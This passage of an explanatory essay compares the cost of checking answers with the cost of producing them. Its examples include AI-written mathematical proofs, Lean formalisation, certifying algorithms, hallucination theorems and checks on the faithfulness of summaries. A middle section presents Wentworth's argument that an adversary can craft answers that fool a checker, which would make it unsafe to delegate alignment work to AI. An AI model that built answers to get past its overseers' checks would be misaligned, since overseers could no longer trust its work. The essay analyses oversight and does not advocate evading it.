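To check this argument, which he found terse, Banks drafted an expanded version with Claude and worked through it line by line until he had verified all 19 pages. Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, instead shortened the proof by replacing its most intricate part with a counting argument and a theorem that D. W. Masser published in 1981. His version is six pages long, and the Oxford mathematician Ben Green's is five, according to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*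 (2026). *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026), another reworking, lists two further versions and a sketch by Terence Tao in its references.

Page counts are therefore a poor measure of how much a reader has to check. Kerr's proof is short for a reader who already accepts Masser's theorem, but others have to look it up and confirm that it applies. Even Banks, who set out to write down every step, proves one small lemma with the single word "Exercise". An expert can fill that gap in a moment, but a Lean kernel would stop there. The second condition holds only partly for prose, because readers supply missing steps from their training and can supply a wrong one without noticing.

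Still, an expert could probably read the five-page version in a few hours, far less time than the decades of failed attempts. That advantage can disappear when AI produces such proofs in bulk. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 open problems at an average of three hours of computing each, and the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. That comes to about 32 hours of machine time per group, and a specialist could easily need that long to check a difficult paper. The first condition compares the certificate with the search, so if AI makes the search a thousand times easier and the papers stay as hard to read, checking is no longer the easier part.

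OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code. According to 新智元, Aaronson remarked that almost no human had yet properly understood any of the long proofs. The same article quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent her career on one of the problems the model solved, as saying that she found that proof unreadable without an AI's help.

Finding an error in a proof is often much quicker than confirming that the whole proof is correct. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page proof of the same result that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people using AI models had pointed out problems. A page number and a short explanation can be enough to show an error, whereas accepting the draft would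 have meant vouching for all 940 pages.

An obvious response is to translate the prose into Lean. Until recently this took more work than reading it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb of 40 hours for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If each page of a research paper takes 20 times as much work, which is a guess, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow would have needed 132,800 hours. OpenAI translated it in 17 hours. But a successful translation certifies only the Lean proof, not the text beside it. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof for that result does not correspond to the written one. A reader who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean version, but still has to check any step they want to reuse from the paper.

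### What a passing test shows

Programmers mostly rely on unit tests, which run a piece of code on a chosen input and compare the output with the expected one. If the expected output is right, a failing test certifies a bug, because it gives an input on which the program goes wrong and anyone can rerun it. A passing test certifies that the program is right on that input, but not that it is right on every input.

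Suppose a program decides whether a year is a leap year by checking whether it is divisible by 4. The program is right about 2023, 2024 and 2000 but wrong about 1900, because a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. In any 400 consecutive years, the program is wrong about three, so 100 tests on randomly chosen years would all pass about 47% of the time.

Freivalds's method checks a matrix product with random trials. If the product is wrong, each trial has at least an even chance of exposing the error, so 20 trials are nearly conclusive. Random tests of an ordinary program offer no such guarantee, because a bug may affect only a single input. Testing every input is rarely possible either. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

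A proof can cover every possible input. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI model converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the model then proved it correct for all inputs. The tests and the proof were both easy to check, but only the proof ruled out an undiscovered case like 1900.

### Programs that return evidence

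A program can also supply a certificate with each answer, so that users don't have to trust the program. Computer scientists call such a program a certifying algorithm. A simple example is an algorithm for two-colouring, the problem of deciding whether you can colour every point in a network red or blue so that linked points always differ. A manager might face this problem when dividing staff into two shifts while keeping certain pairs apart.

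The program colours one point red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red, and so on. If some points are not connected to the first one, it starts again from one of those. If no link joins two points of the same colour, the program returns the colouring, which a checker can verify by looking at each link once. If the program finds a link that does, it traces both points back through the points from which they got their colours until the two trails meet. The trails and the link form a loop with an odd number of points. Colours have to alternate around a loop, which is impossible when the number of points is odd, so this loop certifies that no valid colouring exists.

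Suppose five people, A to E, have the links A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. The program colours A red, B and E blue, then C and D red, but C and D are linked. The trails C–B–A and D–E–A meet at A, which gives a loop of five. To check the answer "impossible", a reader confirms that the five links are on the original list and that five is odd.

Both answers therefore come with evidence. An ordinary program would just report "no", and the user would have to trust it or repeat the work. The checker is useful because it is so simple that almost anyone can get it right, and because it catches a wrong answer on the input the user cares about, which a test suite may never have tried. Checking isn't much faster than solving here, since the program itself needs only one pass through the links.

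With three colours, a valid colouring is still easy to check, but nobody knows a theorem that gives every "no" a short certificate, as the one about odd loops does for two colours.

### The cost of the specification

A certificate for a program also needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. A specification for a compression program might require that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement. Requiring a sorting program's output to be in order is also not enough, because an empty list is in order. The specification must add that the output contains the same items as the input.

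How much work formal verification saves depends on how much simpler it is to specify a task than to do it. A common objection is that a complete specification takes as much work and understanding as the program, so checking saves nothing. That is less true of sorting, where the corrected specification fits in a sentence but a fast method takes some ingenuity. The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case, since its statement takes one line and a formal proof to be checked could run to millions.

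Sharing definitions also reduces the work of checking. Once experts have vetted a definition in Mathlib, every later proof can use it without another review. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used the same approach for cryptographic software. Their tools translate the working code into Lean, separate libraries supply the mathematical definitions the code has to match, and AI systems write the proofs. The kernel rejects any faulty proof the AI writes, but a mistake in the definitions could go undetected.

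As AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the specification becomes a larger share of the remaining work. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that formal proof reduces the human job to checking that the formal statement is the intended one, and adds that wanting "isn't obviously a thing you can outsource". That seems right, though it is more encouraging for mathematics than for most software, because mathematicians often agree on the statement years before anyone has a proof.

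The objection is strongest for programs like one that calculates income tax. Its specification has to include every rate, threshold and exemption in the law, and anyone who has written all of that down exactly has more or less written the program. If they misread an exemption, the program may match its specification and still calculate the wrong tax.

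## When recognising a good answer is harder than producing one

Many answers come without a certificate, and checking one can take more work than producing it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued this in a post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. Commenters raised several good objections, and much of the disagreement is about what the checker receives along with the answer.

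### Wentworth's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People who have thought a lot about P and NP often come to believe that checking an answer is easier than producing it.
2. Their examples come from NP, which by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check.
3. P ≠ NP therefore supports only a narrower claim, that checking is easier than producing among problems for which checking is easy.
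4. Outside NP the order can reverse. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

Even the narrower claim in step 3 is too broad, because NP also contains easy problems such as two-colouring, where solving is about as quick as checking.

Step 4 rests on a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936. Suppose a program H could always predict whether a given program stops on a given input. Somebody could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would stop when given its own text. If H predicts that the program would stop, D runs forever, and if H predicts that the program would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts for it, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

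A program that prints "hello" obviously stops. One commenter gives a harder case, a program that goes through every possible proof from the usual axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds a contradiction. Mathematicians are confident that it runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel shows that those axioms cannot prove this unless they are contradictory.

Another commenter objected that the comparison is lopsided, because the producer writes one program of their own choosing while the checker has to handle every program that anyone might submit. That is true, but people who accept work from others often cannot choose what they receive either. A more serious objection is that Wentworth compares producing a program with checking one that comes with no reason to think it stops. A checker could also ask for a proof that it stops, and reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow.

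### Sending doubtful answers back

The most practical objection in the comments is that a borderline answer can be harder to check than a clear one is to produce. Anyone can make a pile of sand more than six inches tall by making it twelve inches tall, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means. However, the customer can reject the borderline pile and ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who asked for a program that stops can reject one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic.

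A checker who may send answers back only needs a rule that never accepts a bad answer and accepts some good ones. To make sure a program will stop, for example, the checker can accept only programs with no loops and no functions that call themselves, since these stop when they run out of instructions. This rule rejects many programs that do stop, but a willing producer can easily work within it. Some websites similarly let users format comments with a few simple codes instead of raw HTML, the language of web pages, because harmless HTML is easy to write but hard to recognise.

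Wentworth replied that this fails against an adversary, who will look for answers that fool the checker. A checker sends an answer back only after noticing a reason to doubt it, and a skilled adversary leaves none. This is a good reply when the rule for accepting answers is one such as "an experienced reviewer sees nothing wrong". It is much weaker against the rule about loops, because even a skilled adversary cannot write a loop-free program that runs forever. An adversary can therefore exploit the right to resubmit only if some bad answers pass the acceptance rule.

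The same commenter argued that people believe checking is easy more because of everyday experience than because of complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, and investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. Wentworth answered that people tend to outsource tasks that are easy to check, so their experience is a biased sample. He added that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He expects almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation only needs "a meaningful probability of being caught".

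Both have a point, and which one matters more depends on the stakes. An audit that catches one fraud in ten can deter fraud if the penalty is more than ten times the gain. An engineer approving a dam design needs a much better than one-in-ten chance of noticing a fatal flaw. Someone has to find the flaw first, though a critic who does can often demonstrate it quickly.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that this question explains much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. He says Christiano thinks that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make it feasible to delegate work to AI systems, including making AI safe. A commenter suggested that Wentworth had shown only that some properties are hard to check, not that most important ones are. Wentworth replied that one is enough, because if our survival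 depends on a system having a property that nobody can check, people cannot safely hand over the job of ensuring it.

### Rerunning the generator

A more theoretical objection is that checking can never cost more than generating, provided that the problem is fixed and the checker may use any valid system of proof. The argument is short:

1. Take any yes-or-no problem, and suppose that an algorithm A handles every input. It returns a proof when the answer is "yes" and reports failure when there is none.
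2. Define a new kind of certificate, which is a blank page.
3. To check a "yes" with its blank page, run A and accept if A finds a proof.

Checking now takes about as much work as generating, and no more. This is why every problem in P is also in NP.

The argument is correct, but "generating" means something different in Wentworth's example. As another commenter pointed out, the slogan is about finding a solution to a given problem, while Wentworth's producer finds a problem that has a given solution, which is usually easy. No algorithm A exists for deciding whether programs stop, so the objection does not apply to his example.

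Checkers also usually can't rerun the generator, because that takes a copy of A and enough time to repeat the whole job. A copy isn't available if the producer is a person or another company's AI model. Even a checker that can rerun A might get a different answer, and if several answers are correct, the mismatch doesn't show that the original is wrong. If A tosses coins, the checker may have to try every possible sequence of tosses to find one that produces the original answer. For 100 tosses there are about 10^30 sequences. With a record of the actual tosses, the checker would need only a single run.

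### Secret primes, planted solutions and random codes

**A product of two secret primes.** Suppose the task is to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, such as 8,633. To make a very large one, a program can draw random 1,000-digit numbers until it finds two primes. About one in 2,300 numbers of that size is prime, so this takes a few thousand primality tests, which are fast. Multiplying the two primes takes a split second, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. A checker who receives only the product can quickly confirm that it is composite, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to tell whether it has two prime factors or three. If the producer also supplies the primes, the checker needs only one multiplication and two primality tests.

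**A puzzle built around its solution.** Abadi, Allender and colleagues (1990), in *On Generating Solved Instances of Computational Problems*, studied programs that create a problem and its solution together. One of their examples produces a formula for 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds:

1. Choose true or false for each variable by tossing a coin, and keep the choices secret.
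2. Pick three variables at random. There are eight ways to make a clause from them, because each can appear plain or with a "not".
3. The secret choices satisfy seven of the eight. Add one of the seven at random to the formula.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formula is long enough.

The producer knows that the formula has a solution without having searched for one, but a checker who sees only the formula has to look for one.

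This recipe reveals the hidden solution. If a variable is true in that solution, four of the seven permitted clauses contain it plain and only three contain it with a "not". In a long enough formula, anyone can recover the whole solution by counting which form of each variable is more common. Abadi and colleagues tried also requiring each clause to contain at least one false part, which evens out the counts, but if the formula is longer still, statistics about pairs of variables reveal the solution. It is therefore easy to build a puzzle around its solution, but harder to keep the finished puzzle from revealing it.

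As with cryptography in general, P ≠ NP might not be enough to make this possible. Abadi and colleagues proved that a large family of standard proof techniques cannot settle whether it is enough. These techniques would work equally well if every program could consult the same imaginary "oracle", a subroutine that answers certain questions in a single step. The researchers constructed an oracle relative to which P ≠ NP but every puzzle-maker of this kind is insecure. They also showed that if such a puzzle-maker exists for any problem in NP, one exists for satisfiability.

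**A random error-correcting code.** An error-correcting code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it if noise flips a few bits. For example, one could send the messages 00, 10, 01 and 11 as 00000, 11100, 00111 and 11011. Any two of these codewords differ in at least three places, so if one bit flips, the received string is still closer to the codeword that was sent than to any other.

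A much larger code can be built from a table with 100 rows and 1,000 columns, where a coin toss sets each entry to 0 or 1. The codeword for a 100-bit message is the sum of the rows whose positions hold a 1 in the message, added column by column with 1 + 1 counting as 0. In a code of this kind, the smallest number of places where two codewords differ equals the smallest number of ones in any codeword other than the one for the all-zero message.

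This code is almost certainly good. The codeword for any given non-zero message behaves like 1,000 fair coin tosses, so the chance that it has fewer than 300 ones is about 2^−124. There are about 2^100 messages, so the chance that any of their codewords has so few ones is at most about one in 20 million. If none does, the code can repair any 149 flipped bits.

The producer needed only 100,000 coin tosses. A checker who wants certainty has to make sure that no message has a bad codeword, and there are far too many messages to list. Better methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time. A codeword with too few ones would certify that the code is bad, and Alexander Vardy proved in 1997 that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Nobody knows a short certificate for good codes in general. Engineers often avoid the difficulty by choosing codes whose algebraic structure lets them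 prove how far apart the codewords are.

In all three cases the producer knows something about the object's origin that the object itself does not show. For the secret primes and the planted solution, this history contains a certificate that the producer could hand over. A record of the coin tosses would also serve as a certificate because, as Abadi and colleagues observe, a sequence of tosses that makes the generating program output a solved puzzle is a witness that the puzzle has a solution. The official who summarised the railway inquiry may know, after reading all 1,000 passages, that nothing important is missing, but a reader cannot tell this from the 20 claims.

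The history of the random code is weaker evidence. It shows that the table came from fair tosses, which makes a bad code very unlikely but not impossible, so even the producer cannot be certain that the code is good. A dishonest producer could also plant a codeword with too few ones and mix it into the other rows, and the finished table would look much the same. A checker can rule this out by watching the tosses, or by knowing that the entries came from a source the producer could not influence, such as a later public lottery draw.

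### When many answers are correct

The random code was easy to produce because nearly every table works. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally how the number of correct answers affects whether producing one is easier than recognising one.

If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce that answer can also check a proposed one by comparing it with their own. Being able to check answers helps much less with producing one, because the only general method is to try candidates one at a time, and there may be exponentially many.

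Suppose many answers are correct. One way to generate an answer is to draw candidates at random and check each until one passes. If S is the set of all possible answers and A is the set of correct ones, this takes |S|/|A| draws on average. When one candidate in 50 is correct, this takes an average of 50 draws, however long the answers are.

This procedure still includes at least one check, so it takes at least as much work as checking. Producing an answer takes less work than checking one only if the producer can skip the check. The producer can do that if nearly every candidate is correct, as with the random code, or if they know how to build an answer well within the set of correct answers, like the twelve-inch pile of sand.

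When a question has many correct answers, it is also harder to check a response by comparing it with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues give the example of drawing a network in which two chosen points are a certain number of links apart. A correct drawing may look nothing like the reference answer, so it is better to measure the distance directly with a fast algorithm.

Chandak and colleagues give the example of producing two networks that are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Producing such a pair is easy, since one network can have three links and the other four. Checking a pair can be much harder, because a checker may receive two networks with 20 points each and the same number of links, which leaves about 2.4 × 10^18 possible relabellings. Chandak and colleagues say that checking an arbitrary pair is NP-hard, meaning at least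 as hard as every problem in NP, but nobody has proved this. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm for it that is far faster than any known method for an NP-hard problem. The example still holds in a weaker form, because the known general methods for checking a pair take much more work than drawing two networks with different numbers of links.

Checking can still be easy when there are many correct answers. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and you can tell whether a number is odd from its last digit. The number of correct answers affects how easy it is to produce one, but the difficulty of checking depends on how complicated the boundary is between correct and incorrect answers.

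### Why generating can produce more errors than classifying

Two theorems about language models seem to conflict on whether producing a good answer is harder than recognising one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a model's error rate when generating is at least roughly twice its error rate when classifying statements as valid or not. Their theorem concerns base models, which have been trained to imitate a large body of text but not yet trained further to become assistants.

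Suppose that V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and that the training text contains no errors. To turn the model into a classifier, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Then test this classifier on a mixture in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random members of E. The theorem is that

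generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model produces a statement above the cut-off and how often the training distribution does. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small, because if the two rates differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the text.

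The proof looks at the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

- **It accepts a false statement.** The model gives this statement a probability above 1/|E|, so it generates it more often than a random draw from E would.
- **It rejects a valid statement.** Training texts then sometimes fall below the cut-off, and by calibration the model's own outputs fall there about as often. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of those outputs, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are false.

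Adding these up gives the formula. The 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the test.

For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the formula gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

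The example also shows that the factor of two largely reflects a difference in scale, rather than generating being twice as hard. A classifier that knows nothing is wrong about half the time, while a generator that knows nothing is almost always wrong. The more useful result is that facts nobody could classify from the training data will cause errors in generation. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of them appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong.

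A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. Neither does one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

### Why detecting errors can be harder than avoiding them

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They built on work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who modelled learning as a game. An adversary picks a "language" K, here the set of all true statements, from a known and possibly infinite list of languages. The adversary then reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order, so that each eventually appears.

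In this game a generator succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces is a new member of K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that this is possible for every such list of infinite languages. A detector also has access to the set G of everything a model might output. It succeeds if, from some point on, it correctly reports whether all of G lies inside K. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this is possible only if a learner could eventually identify K itself, which is impossible for most lists.

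For example, suppose the true statements are whole numbers, and K contains either every whole number from some unknown floor upwards (such as −7, −6, −5 and so on) or all whole numbers. A generator that always produces a positive number larger than any it has seen is never wrong.

Now suppose that a detector has to judge a model that might output any whole number. The model makes errors if there is a floor, and otherwise it does not. The adversary can defeat the detector as follows:

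1. Reveal only numbers from 0 upwards. As long as this continues, the floor seems to be 0, so the detector must eventually report errors.
2. Then reveal −1, and carry on as if the floor were −1. The detector must again eventually report errors.
3. Continue in the same way with −2, −3 and so on.

The adversary eventually reveals every whole number, so there was no floor and the model made no errors. But the detector reported errors infinitely often. This happens because a learner that sees only correct examples never sees a counterexample to a guess that is too large, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains for the related task of identifying K.

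Detection and identification are equivalent because each can be used to achieve the other. A learner who can identify K can test the model's possible outputs against it, one after another. A learner with a working detector can apply it to each candidate language as if that language were a model's output. The detector eventually flags any candidate that contains something outside K, and any candidate that lacks part of K is ruled out when a missing statement appears. The learner always guesses the earliest candidate not ruled out so far, and eventually settles on K.

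The difficulty disappears if the adversary goes through all statements, true and false, and labels each one correctly. The detector then reports errors as soon as it finds that the model can output a statement labelled false. In the example, a single number labelled "below the floor" is enough for the detector to report errors. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this method of detection works for every list of languages.

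The two theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

| | Kalai and colleagues | Karbasi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the generator must do | Match the whole range of the training text, including rare facts | Produce any new true statement |
| What the checker learns from | Examples labelled valid or false | Correct examples only, for the impossibility result |
| What the checker judges | Single statements, with an average error rate | Everything that the model could ever output |
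| When success counts | For the model as it is now | After some finite time, with no limit on how long |

The generator's freedom probably matters most. In the example about whole numbers, the generator never produces a number near the floor, but a base model that imitates its training text has to produce birthdays, including those it has barely learned. Karbasi and colleagues note that when later researchers required generators to cover more of K, the task became harder, and in some cases as hard as identification. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, showed that for some larger, uncountable collections of languages, even a generator with complete freedom can succeed only if it may keep making errors forever, though they can become vanishingly rare.

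The impossibility result also depends on requiring the detector to judge everything the model could output. In the same game, a detector that has to judge only one statement can succeed by calling it false until it appears among the examples and true from then on, because a true statement eventually appears. This rule would be useless in practice, since it rejects every true statement that nobody has written down yet.

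Karbasi and colleagues think their results help explain why language models have been poor at detecting errors, and why human feedback improves them. That is plausible, but real detectors usually judge one answer at a time, and many have learned from labelled mistakes. The positive result assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label, but there may be nobody who can supply labels for the answers that are hardest to check.

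## Showing one unfaithful claim versus certifying a whole summary

A summary can be checked for faithfulness against the source alone, so it is possible to count how much of the source a checker has to read. Whether it is easier to show that a summary is wrong or that it is right depends on the kind of claim being checked. One bad claim is enough to make a summary unfaithful, but some claims are harder to refute than to confirm.

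### Counting the passages a checker has to open

Theorists use a model that treats the source as a list of passages and measures the checker's work by the number of passages opened, ignoring any time spent thinking. Beforehand, somebody who knows the source gives the checker the best possible hint about which passages to open. The checker may use the hint to choose passages but must base the verdict only on what those passages say.

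A set of opened passages certifies an answer if the answer would be the same for every possible source that matches the real one on those passages. The certificate complexity of a question is the size of the smallest such set for the source where that size is largest. Arora and Barak (2006), in *Decision Trees*, define it this way for bit strings, where each bit corresponds to a passage.

One of their examples is the OR function, which is 1 if at least one bit is 1. For the inquiry report, let a passage count as 1 if it records a reply by the operator to the March warning. If passage 640 records a reply, opening that passage proves that the report mentions one. If no passage does, the only certificate is the entire report. A checker who opens every passage except 417 cannot rule out a reply there, because the other 999 passages could be the same either way.

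The hint could even be a complete copy of the report. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (2026) studies a checker who already holds a supposed copy of the input and opens parts of the real input to see whether they match. A copy does not reduce the work of confirming that the report never mentions a reply, because the copy might be wrong in the one passage the checker didn't compare. Without a hint, the checker may have to open all 1,000 passages whether the answer is "yes" or "no". With the best hint, the checker needs to open only one passage to confirm a "yes", but still has to open all 1,000 to confirm a "no".

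The difference is sometimes less extreme. Arora and Barak also consider whether a network is connected. Among 100 towns there are 4,950 possible direct roads, and 99 well-chosen roads are enough to prove that a driver can get from any town to any other. Proving that a driver can't means showing that no road joins one group of towns to the rest. If each group has 50 towns, the checker has to confirm that 2,500 possible roads don't exist.

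Arora and Barak compare a short certificate for "yes" to membership of NP, and a short certificate for "no" to membership of coNP. The comparison is loose, because in this model a question is easy if both answers have short certificates. If k passages are always enough to certify the right answer, a checker with no hint needs at most k² passages. Buhrman and de Wolf survey many relations of this kind in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*. This bound helps little with summaries, because certifying the answer "no passage supports this" can take all 1,000 passages.

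### Supported, contradicted and unsupported claims

A claim is unfaithful if the source either contradicts it or contains nothing to support it. The program in *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits an AI-written answer into claims and labels each one entailed, contradicted or baseless. It returns the sentences that justify an entailed or contradicted label, but it must return none for a baseless claim, because no sentence shows that support is missing.

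Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a short policy on free trials. One part of an answer says "verification is not required", and pointing to the one sentence of the policy that it conflicts with is enough to show the error. The answer also promises priority email support, which the policy never mentions. Showing that this promise is baseless requires going through the whole source, which is easy when it has four sentences but not when it has 1,000 passages.

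In the inquiry report, the number of passages needed depends on whether the verdict rests on something present or something absent.

| Claim in the summary | What the report contains | Passages needed to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning arrived in March | Passage 212 gives that date | 1, to show support |
| The warning arrived in May | Passage 212 gives the date as March | 1, to show a contradiction |
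| The operator had ignored two earlier warnings | Nothing about earlier warnings | All 1,000, to show that support is missing |
| The report records no reply to the warning | No reply anywhere | All 1,000, to show support |
| The report records no reply to the warning | A reply in passage 640 | 1, to show a contradiction |

The claim about replies is quick to refute and slow to confirm, which fits the usual slogan. The slogan is wrong about the claim that the operator ignored two earlier warnings. If the report supported that claim, one or two passages would be enough to show it. Because the report doesn't, a critic has to read all of it to prove the claim unfaithful.

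The counts of 1 in the table are also correct only if no other passage changes the meaning of the one quoted. Suppose passage 870 corrects passage 212, stating that the warning actually arrived in May. It would then be a mistake to quote passage 212 against the May date or in support of March. In the strict model, any unread passage could be such a correction, so checking even a local claim would require the whole report. People normally assume that a report does not quietly revise itself, or that it keeps its corrections in a known place. Short certificates for prose depend on conventions like these, which a contract with definitions and exceptions scattered across its schedules may not follow.

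Yu and colleagues designed their program to address this problem by checking each claim first against short stretches of text and then against the whole document. In one set of 408 answers, the second check raised the share of unfaithful answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8%. In a larger set, it caught more unfaithful answers but also raised more false alarms, with no overall gain. Part of the benefit comes from claims whose support is scattered. One claim about the free trial follows only from three sentences together, so no two neighbouring sentences are enough to support it.

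Some claims are neither fully supported nor contradicted by the source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes claims that appear in the source but have lost a critical qualifier, changed direction or been put in a context that alters their meaning. For example, a report might state that the operator agreed to replace the signal once the regulator had paid, while the summary says only that the operator agreed to replace it. The refutation is short if the condition is in the same passage, but if it is forty pages later, someone has to know that it's there.

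### Reading costs for the inquiry summary

As estimated earlier, checking the official's summary would take 16 minutes if two passages were enough for each of the 20 claims. Suppose they are enough for only 15, the local claims. Reading those 30 passages, or 3,000 words, takes 12 minutes. The other five are global claims, which depend on the whole report.

To be certain that the report never mentions a reply, a checker has to read all 100,000 words, which takes six hours and forty minutes. Confirming that the March warning was the only one takes just as much reading, because the checker needs one passage that records it and the other 999 to rule out a second. But a checker can test several such claims in one reading, looking for replies and other warnings at the same time.

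"Mostly" is cheaper if an estimate will do. Suppose the summary states that most of the report's passages deal with maintenance. An exact certificate would consist of 501 passages about maintenance. Alternatively, the checker can open m passages at random and use the share about maintenance as an estimate. About 19 times in 20, the error will be no more than roughly

2 × √(p(1 − p)/m)

where p is the true share. This is largest when p is one half, and for 100 passages it comes to 10 percentage points. The checker reads 10,000 words, which takes 40 minutes. If 70 of the 100 passages deal with maintenance, the claim is almost certainly right, but if 54 do, the sample doesn't settle it. The length of the report hardly matters, so 100 passages would do about as well for a report ten times as long.

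Sampling is much worse at checking "never". If exactly one passage records a reply, 100 random passages have a 10% chance of including it.

Global claims may be common. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) asked readers to write pairs of true and false claims about books, nearly all recent novels. The books averaged 98,500 words, almost the same length as the inquiry report. For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book was needed to tell which claim was true. One or two sentences were enough for 12.4% of these pairs, and a longer passage for 39.7%. The other 47.9% needed reasoning over the whole book. That share is probably lower for an official report, which states more of its findings outright than a novel does.

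A writer can often make a global claim easier to check by narrowing it. Suppose passages 631 to 650 cover the operator's correspondence. A reader can confirm "The section on correspondence records no reply" by reading 2,000 words, which takes eight minutes. Readers must still decide whether a reply could appear elsewhere, but they at least know what the official looked at.

Software can also reduce the work. A text search for "reply" covers all 1,000 passages instantly, though it misses a sentence saying the operator "wrote back". A language model can read the whole report much faster than a person, so the main difficulty becomes noticing what matters in the text rather than reading it.

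### Spot checks

Checkers who cannot afford to check every claim often check a few. Suppose a summary has n claims, of which k are false, and the checker picks m at random and judges each one correctly. The probability of finding at least one false claim is

1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that all m choices miss the false claims. When only one claim is false, the whole expression simplifies to m/n. Checking 5 claims out of 20 therefore finds a single false one 25% of the time.

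The chance rises to 45% if two claims are false and 72% if four are. Spot checks are therefore good for identifying careless work but poor for certifying a nearly perfect summary. To have a 90% chance of finding one false claim among 20, the checker must check 18. But if an official writes ten summaries with one false claim in each, checking five claims in every summary has a 94% chance of catching at least one mistake. This may be enough to decide whether to keep employing the official, but it doesn't make the next summary safe to act on.

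The formula also assumes that each claim is equally likely to be picked. In practice, checkers will probably choose claims that are easy to check. If the false claim is one of the five global ones and the checker samples only from the 15 local ones, the chance of finding it is zero.

### Quotations and citations as certificates

A checker can avoid having to prove that support is absent by requiring the writer to show where it is. Otherwise, the checker would have to read the whole report to reject the claim about two earlier warnings with certainty. Under this rule, the checker reads only the two passages that the official cited, sees that they don't support the claim, and sends it back. The checker will sometimes reject a faithful claim because its citation is wrong, but the writer can then correct the citation, which is impossible for a claim that the report doesn't support.

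*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* introduced GopherCite, an early system of this kind, in 2022. GopherCite answered questions with quotations from its sources. A program confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the source. People then judged whether the quotation supported the answer, and their ratings helped train the model. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. It helped establish citation recall, the share of claims supported by their cited sources, as the usual measure.

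The mechanical part, searching the source for the quoted words, works as well as any certificate for a puzzle, so it makes sense to leave it to an ordinary program. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models could spot legal citations that point to the wrong page. Among the hard cases that included a quotation and that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, 92% quoted words that were not on the cited page. A text search would have exposed nearly all of these errors.

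Deciding whether a genuine quotation supports a claim still takes judgement. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this on medical claims that carried at least one word-for-word quotation. The quotations supported 99.5% of GPT-5.4 mini's claims by a lenient standard, but only 62.4% by a strict one. Its strict rate was 77% for sentences of under 25 words and 52% for those of 35 words or more, probably because a long sentence makes several claims and the quotation covers only some of them. But GPT-5 mini's strict rate, which was 79% overall, did not decline steadily with length.

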